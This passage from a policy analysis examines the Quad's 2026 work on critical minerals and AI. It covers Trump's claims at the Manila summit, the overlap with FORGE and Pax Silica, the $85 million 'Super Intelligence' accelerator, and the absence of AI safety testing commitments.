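The ministers also said that the four export credit agencies would meet in Tokyo on 18 November to identify opportunities for practical cooperation. These agencies could do more for the initiative than any other Quad body because they can lend. They had agreed in 2024 to share information about projects, but two years later the plan was still to look for opportunities. No joint loan or guarantee for a minerals project is known to have followed.

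On 17 November, the day before the agencies were due to meet, Trump announced in Manila that the four countries had signed several agreements on critical minerals and rare earths, according to Hilotin. The Dominican Republic Post's *Trump announces critical minerals agreements at Quad meeting in Manila* (2026) also reported the claim.

The official record shows no new agreement. The leaders' joint text, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), has six items, on subjects from a business forum to counterterrorism. None is about minerals, and the word "minerals" does not appear in the text. The nearest passages are a complaint about "arbitrary export restrictions" and a phrase about securing critical supply chains. However, Albanese said in his opening remarks that the leaders planned to discuss minerals, according to EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Put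 Critical Minerals and AI on Manila Agenda* (2026).

Trump was probably describing existing agreements. Reuters (2026) had reported in May that the ministers "signed pacts" on critical minerals, and the United States already had its three bilateral agreements. If so, his claim is roughly true of the past eighteen months but misleading as news from the summit.

Trump's other claim, about catching up with China's rare earth production, is much harder to defend. "We're going to catch them within 10 months, they say," he told reporters, without saying who "they" were. The US Geological Survey estimates that US mines produced about 45,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2024 and Chinese mines about 270,000. To catch up, US mines would have to produce six times as much, and China's lead is larger in processing and larger still in magnets. MP's new magnet plant, the centrepiece of the Pentagon deal, is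 not due to start up until 2028.

### Who gets the refineries?

A commentary in India Narrative, summarised in an IANS article on India's mineral programmes, criticises the framework for setting aside nothing for processing in India. India could end up buying its raw minerals from Australia instead of China while still importing the more valuable processed materials. The commentary calls for a list of Indian projects ready for investment, with public commitments from each country. It also recommends that Indian firms buy stakes in Australian mines and sign long-term offtake agreements, and that foreign partners license their technology and manufacture in India.

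The framework does not set money aside for any other country either, and an Indian refinery clearly qualifies for support. India can also contribute its own money, as its cabinet recently approved 2,814 crore rupees (roughly $300 million) for lithium and nickel processing. The request for a project list is still sensible, because without one nobody outside the four governments can tell whether Indian plants are getting support or are only eligible for it.

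This complaint reflects a rivalry that the framework leaves unresolved. Australia wants to refine more of its own ore, India wants refineries for its own industry, and the United States is paying for plants at home, but ore refined in one country cannot supply a refinery in another. The gallium project suggests one way to share the benefits, with Australia getting the plant and its partners getting access to the metal. Such deals will be harder to reach when more than one government wants to host the plant.

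In *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement*, Dhruva Jaishankar of ORF America, the Indian foreign minister's son, saw a "heavy emphasis on recovery and recycling" in the framework. Recycling is only one of the framework's three parts, but it is the part that received the $10 million. It may also be the easiest place to start, because a small recycling plant costs far less than a refinery and does not threaten another member's plans.

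### Does the Quad duplicate FORGE?

In February 2026, three months before the framework, the United States launched a much larger minerals grouping called FORGE, the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement. Hilotin describes it as a preferential trade and investment framework and says 54 countries and the European Union attended the launch meeting. At the meeting, Vice President Vance proposed a trading zone with minimum mineral prices, upheld by tariffs. Shalal reports that by October the United States was also assembling a coalition of G20 countries worried about China's dominance in minerals.

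A price floor makes more sense in the larger group, because the more buyers it covers, the fewer manufacturers outside it can undercut those inside. Finance is a better reason for the Quad to exist separately, since four governments can agree on a particular plant more easily than fifty can. But until they choose one, a company looking for support has little reason to approach the Quad instead of Washington or its own government. The US money may also become less dependable. Hilotin cites a Bloomberg report that Trump-backed minerals deals face growing pressure after the midterm elections.

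### China's charge of double standards

China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, gave the ministry's usual answer in May: "We do not support forming exclusive small groupings or bloc confrontation" (quoted in Newsday, 2026). After the Atlanta meeting, Chinese academics made a more detailed case in Deng and Chu (2026), *Quad's economic coercion claims slammed for double standards*, published by the state-run Global Times. Xin Qiang of Fudan University pointed out that the United States taxes Chinese goods, restricts exports of advanced chip technology to China and subsidises its own chipmakers. Chen Hong of East China Normal University said Washington describes its own export controls as national security measures but China's as economic coercion.

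Rubio replied in Atlanta that the Quad is not "an anti-China or anti-anybody coalition" and that the statement objected to behaviour "coming repetitively from one country". He thus conceded that the complaint is about China, but he did not answer the charge of hypocrisy.

The Chinese critics are right about subsidies. The ministers complain of "non-market policies", yet their own framework lists subsidies among its tools and raises the possibility of managed prices. They could defend these measures as a response to a market that China already distorts, but the measures would still be non-market policies. The ministers have a better argument on export controls, because they object to "arbitrary" restrictions and coercion, not to all controls imposed on security grounds. But both sides cite national security, and outsiders can rarely check their reasons.

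Chen also expects differing interests to divide the members. Australia sells a great deal to China and has only recently repaired relations with it, while India would rather build its own industry than follow Washington. These interests limit how far the Quad will go, though both countries can finance a refinery without quarreling with Beijing.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, asked who had disrupted the supply chains first. The question is fair for the rare earth controls of April 2025, since Chinese state media presented them as a response to Trump's tariffs. It applies less well to Japan, which lost access to some Chinese minerals after its prime minister talked about Taiwan.

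## AI, chips and the Manila leaders' summit, 2026

In July 2025 the Quad's ministers covered AI, semiconductors and three other fields in half a sentence. By the end of October 2026 they had promised more than $85 million for AI in the Indo-Pacific. Trump promoted the scheme in November at his first Quad leaders' summit.

### Two projects that survived

Only two of the funded technology projects on the 2024 Wilmington list appear by name in the Australian Foreign Minister's May 2026 factsheet. One is AI-ENGAGE, a research programme on AI in farming. The four governments offered at least $7.5 million for it in 2024 and have since announced over $6 million in awards to six international projects. The researchers will use AI, robotics and sensors to develop tools that help farmers raise yields and control pests.

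The other surviving project, the Open RAN mobile network in Palau, has moved slowly. The leaders announced it in May 2023, and the project selected its suppliers only in February 2026. The network should give Palau secure 4G and 5G connections. Palau has about 18,000 people, so the $20 million budget is more than $1,000 per resident. The project can show that equipment from several suppliers works together on a Pacific island, but it won't show much about what such a network would cost in a larger country.

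The factsheet does not mention the Open RAN academy in the Philippines, the BioExplore project, 5G in Tuvalu or the chip contingency network. The governments may still be working on some of these, since a factsheet mostly covers recent news.

In May the ministers also added work on technical standards. The four countries plan to cooperate on standards for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. This could matter commercially, because manufacturers everywhere build to the standard the industry adopts, and companies whose patents it uses collect royalties. The countries also plan a "translation guide" between their digital identity standards, so that governments and companies in one country can more easily work with another's systems. Both projects need only a few specialists and little money.

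### Pax Silica

In a bigger change in May, the ministers tied the Quad's technology work to Pax Silica, a partnership outside the Quad. In the joint statement published by Australia's foreign minister, they welcomed Pax Silica as "a pillar of our shared economic security agenda".

Pax Silica is a US-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and computing. Australia and Japan signed its founding declaration in December 2025. India, which then faced US tariffs of 50%, was not among the founders. It joined in February 2026, the same month Washington and New Delhi agreed on their trade framework. All four Quad countries were members before the ministers met in New Delhi.

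The partnership treats minerals, chips and computing as one problem because computing depends on chips, and chips depend on minerals. Refiners supply purified silicon, gallium and other materials to chip factories, which make the processors and memory that other companies build into servers. Data centres need enough electricity to run the servers, and telecoms networks to connect them to users. A shortage at one step delays the later ones, so a chip factory can be held up by a lack of gallium, and a country that spends billions on data centres can still have to wait for chips. The ministers used the same reasoning in May when they welcomed cooperation across "the full technology stack".

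On 15 November 2026, two days before the Manila summit, all four Quad countries signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration. The other signatories were Britain, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026). The ten governments adopted a common framework for identifying the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that AI depends on, and promised to protect them together. The US State Department said this turned shared principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline".

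The list of signatories helps explain why the Quad would rely on Pax Silica. South Korea is a leading producer of memory chips, and the Gulf states have energy and capital for data centres. The Quad has no comparable producer of advanced processors outside the United States. But neither the Quad nor the San Francisco list includes Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced processors, or the Netherlands, home to the only company that makes the machines for printing them.

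By relying on Pax Silica, the Quad avoids building a similar scheme but has less to do on chips. Its minerals initiative likewise overlaps with FORGE, the larger US minerals grouping. Because Washington convenes Pax Silica, the other three governments have less say over this "pillar" than over a Quad text, which needs their agreement.

### The Atlanta package

The ministers announced the Quad's own new technology work on 31 October, when they met in Atlanta alongside a G20 meeting. They issued a joint press release on economic prosperity and security. Their talks lasted about 40 minutes, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *日米豪印外相、アトランタで今年3回目の会合 AI支援に8500万ドル超の意向* (2026).

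Its largest sum was for AI. The ministers said they intended to provide more than $85 million in funding and technical help for access to trusted AI, partly through a new Quad SI Accelerator. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Accelerator is meant to coordinate and fund work that helps Indo-Pacific countries obtain and use AI.

Jha pointed out that the ministers did not specify what each country would contribute or how they would distribute the assistance. It is also unclear how much of the money will pass through the Accelerator. These details matter because a grant that lets a Pacific government choose its own system is very different from credit that it can spend only with one American company.

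The sum is nearly twice the roughly $45 million for telecoms, AI and biotechnology on the Wilmington list. Split equally among ten countries, it would be about $8.5 million each. That could be enough to train officials, buy access to existing AI services or adapt a model to a local language, but a large data centre costs far more.

The four governments will look for chokepoints in the supply of advanced semiconductors and AI hardware before these cause disruptions. A chokepoint is a step that depends on one supplier or very few. Gallium is an obvious candidate because China has a near-monopoly on it.

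The Quad has set out to do this before. In September 2021 the leaders launched an initiative to map chipmaking capacity and identify vulnerabilities, and in 2024 they welcomed the contingency network for supply risks. Governments have good reasons not to publish their weak points, so outsiders can't easily judge what either effort achieved, but a third announcement in five years suggests that the first two may not have resolved the problem. Removing a chokepoint also costs much more than finding one, and the reports from Atlanta mention no money for removal.

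In telecoms, the ministers agreed to identify priority countries for cooperation on 5G, 6G, Open RAN and networks that use AI to manage their radio equipment. They also want a pipeline of trusted 5G projects, which would follow the Quad's project in Palau. In Atlanta, Rubio cited the Palau project as the kind of specific work he wanted the Quad to build on, Shalal reported.

### Why the Quad writes "Super Intelligence"

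The ministers used the term "AI" in May. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead, without changing the legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The new term appeared in the Atlanta press release a month later.

The other three governments accepted the term "Super Intelligence" with a footnote. The version in the Manila text, published by the Prime Minister of Australia, reads: "In Australia, India, and Japan, 'Super Intelligence' refers to 'artificial intelligence.'" Japan's foreign ministry went a little further in its translation of the Atlanta release, putting "AI" first and "SI" in brackets, as 日本時事新聞 reported. The footnote resembles the "Middle East/West Asia" compromise of May, except that the American term is in the main text and the other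 governments' term is in the footnote.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean a system far more capable than humans in almost every field. The Accelerator covers AI in general, and nothing in the Quad's texts suggests any plan to build such systems, but a reader who misses the footnote could conclude that four governments are paying to spread them around the Pacific.

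### What the leaders agreed in Manila

Trump, Albanese, Modi and Takaichi met in Manila on 17 November, on the sidelines of the regional summits. It was the first Quad leaders' summit since September 2024 and the first Trump had attended.

They issued a joint press release of about a page, with a general introduction and six items. The table compares these items with what the governments had already announced or done.

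| Item | Before the summit | Added in Manila |
|---|---|---|
| Business Leaders' Forum | Announced in Atlanta | A date in early 2027 |
| Quad SI Accelerator | Announced in Atlanta | The leaders' endorsement |
| Maritime surveillance | Launched in New Delhi, with an exercise in 2027 announced in Atlanta | The types of aircraft taking part |
| Undersea cables | Existing partnership on telecoms cables | Australian support for electricity cables |
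| Cybersecurity | Senior officials met in October | A promise of "enhanced" cooperation |
| Counterterrorism | Existing working group and exercises | A promise to strengthen this work |

The extension to electricity cables is the clearest new commitment, although the leaders gave no figure for it. Most of the rest repeats or endorses what ministers had already announced, as is common at summits, but the list makes it look newer. For example, the leaders called the maritime scheme "a new initiative" almost six months after the ministers launched it.

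Trump similarly announced more than $85 million in Manila to expand access to trusted Super Intelligence, according to Open Magazine's *Trump announces 4 Quad initiatives in Manila* (2026). This was presumably the same money the ministers had announced in Atlanta, since they gave the same figure. His claim of new minerals agreements had even less support in the joint text.

The Business Leaders' Forum will bring executives together with officials and policy experts to promote commercial deals. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said India was "very interested" in hosting it in the first quarter of 2027, according to IANS's *Outcomes of Manila summit demonstrate breadth of Quad agenda* (2026). Dasgupta gives the venue as Mumbai, but the joint text names no host. The forum could help attract private investment, which the Quad needs because it has little public money of its own. The minerals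 framework relies on private investors for part of its $20 billion.

The leaders left out several topics that their ministers had covered. The Manila text does not mention semiconductors, Pax Silica or 5G, all of which featured in Atlanta. It opposes attempts to change the status quo by force or coercion but does not mention North Korea or the South China Sea, although the ministers had given each a paragraph in May.

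Some of this follows from the length, but Trump's diplomacy with Beijing may also have played a part. Two weeks before the summit, Jiji Press's *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026) noted that he aimed to meet Xi twice more before the end of the year, and a text about disputed islands would have made those meetings more awkward. Still, the leaders kept the complaint about "arbitrary export restrictions", which Beijing would have recognised as a reference to China.

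### The case for Manila and the doubts

Misri called the meeting "very practical and pragmatic" and said its results showed the breadth of the Quad's agenda and would deliver "tangible public goods". Modi wrote that the summit had given the four countries' shared vision "fresh momentum", with "concrete goals for the next phase of our cooperation".

That description fits maritime surveillance best, because the countries already own the patrol aircraft and Misri said the first exercise would take place off Guam in March 2027, alongside a US-led exercise called Sea Dragon. It fits the AI scheme worst, because the leaders affirmed the scheme's importance but named no recipient country and no date for the first grant.

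The experts in Dasgupta's analysis saw three risks for the Quad: Trump's transactional style, vague plans for minerals and AI, and each member's trade with China. The published texts make it hard to dispute that the AI plans are vague. The worry about Trump also gained support eight days after the summit, when his administration proposed new tariffs on India and Japan, two of the three partners he had just met.

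Trade with China seems a smaller obstacle to the AI work than to the rest of the agenda. Australia and Japan are unlikely to lose many exports by paying for AI services in a third country. Cooperation on chips is riskier, because measures to protect sensitive technology can easily become restrictions on sales to Chinese customers.

The leaders did not announce a date or host for another summit. Doing so would have been one of the easier ways to show, after a gap of almost 26 months between summits, that Manila was more than a convenient stop on Trump's trip.

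### "Trusted" AI and safety testing

The Quad's AI agenda in 2026 is mostly about who supplies the technology. The word "trusted" recurs, but the published texts do not define it. In telecoms, Western governments use it mainly for suppliers they believe Beijing cannot influence, and it probably means much the same here. Jacob (2026), in *Quad sharpens economic, maritime strategy amid growing concerns over China's influence*, read the Atlanta statement as a response to Chinese economic power, although the ministers did not name China. In Manila, Trump said he wanted AI's future to be "dominated by" like-minded nations. On this reading, whether a system counts as trusted depends on its maker's nationality, regardless of any test results.

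The July 2025, May 2026 and Manila texts deal with access, deployment and supply, and none contains a commitment to test AI systems for safety. Neither Jha's detailed account of the Atlanta release nor the Japanese report, which draws on the foreign ministry's documents, mentions such a commitment.

The Quad's 2021 principles warned against oppressive uses of technology, and at Wilmington its leaders backed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. By 2026, only the last of those terms was still in regular use, in the form "trusted", and it had come to describe suppliers more than AI systems.

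The Quad had never had a programme for testing AI models, so Trump's administration did not shut one down. The earlier statements of values and the talks on AI standards did not oblige any of the four governments to test a particular model before recommending it.

The Quad could also arguably leave safety testing to other bodies. Australia, Japan and the United States helped found an international network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024, and its specialists are better suited to testing than the Quad's foreign ministries. But India was not a founding member, so the network does not fully replace cooperation among the four countries.

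The omission matters more now that the Quad intends to pay for AI in other countries. If a small island's health ministry adopts a system to sort patients by urgency, it needs to know how often the system makes mistakes, including in the local language, but it may have no staff who can test this. A system from a friendly country may still be inaccurate. The Accelerator could pay for testing, since its purposes include technical assistance.

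Commercial interests, however, may discourage testing. In July 2025 Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to models and applications. A fund that helps Indo-Pacific governments adopt trusted AI would fit that policy well, and American companies would probably be the main suppliers. If Washington judges the Accelerator by how many customers it finds for them, officials could see testing as a delay.
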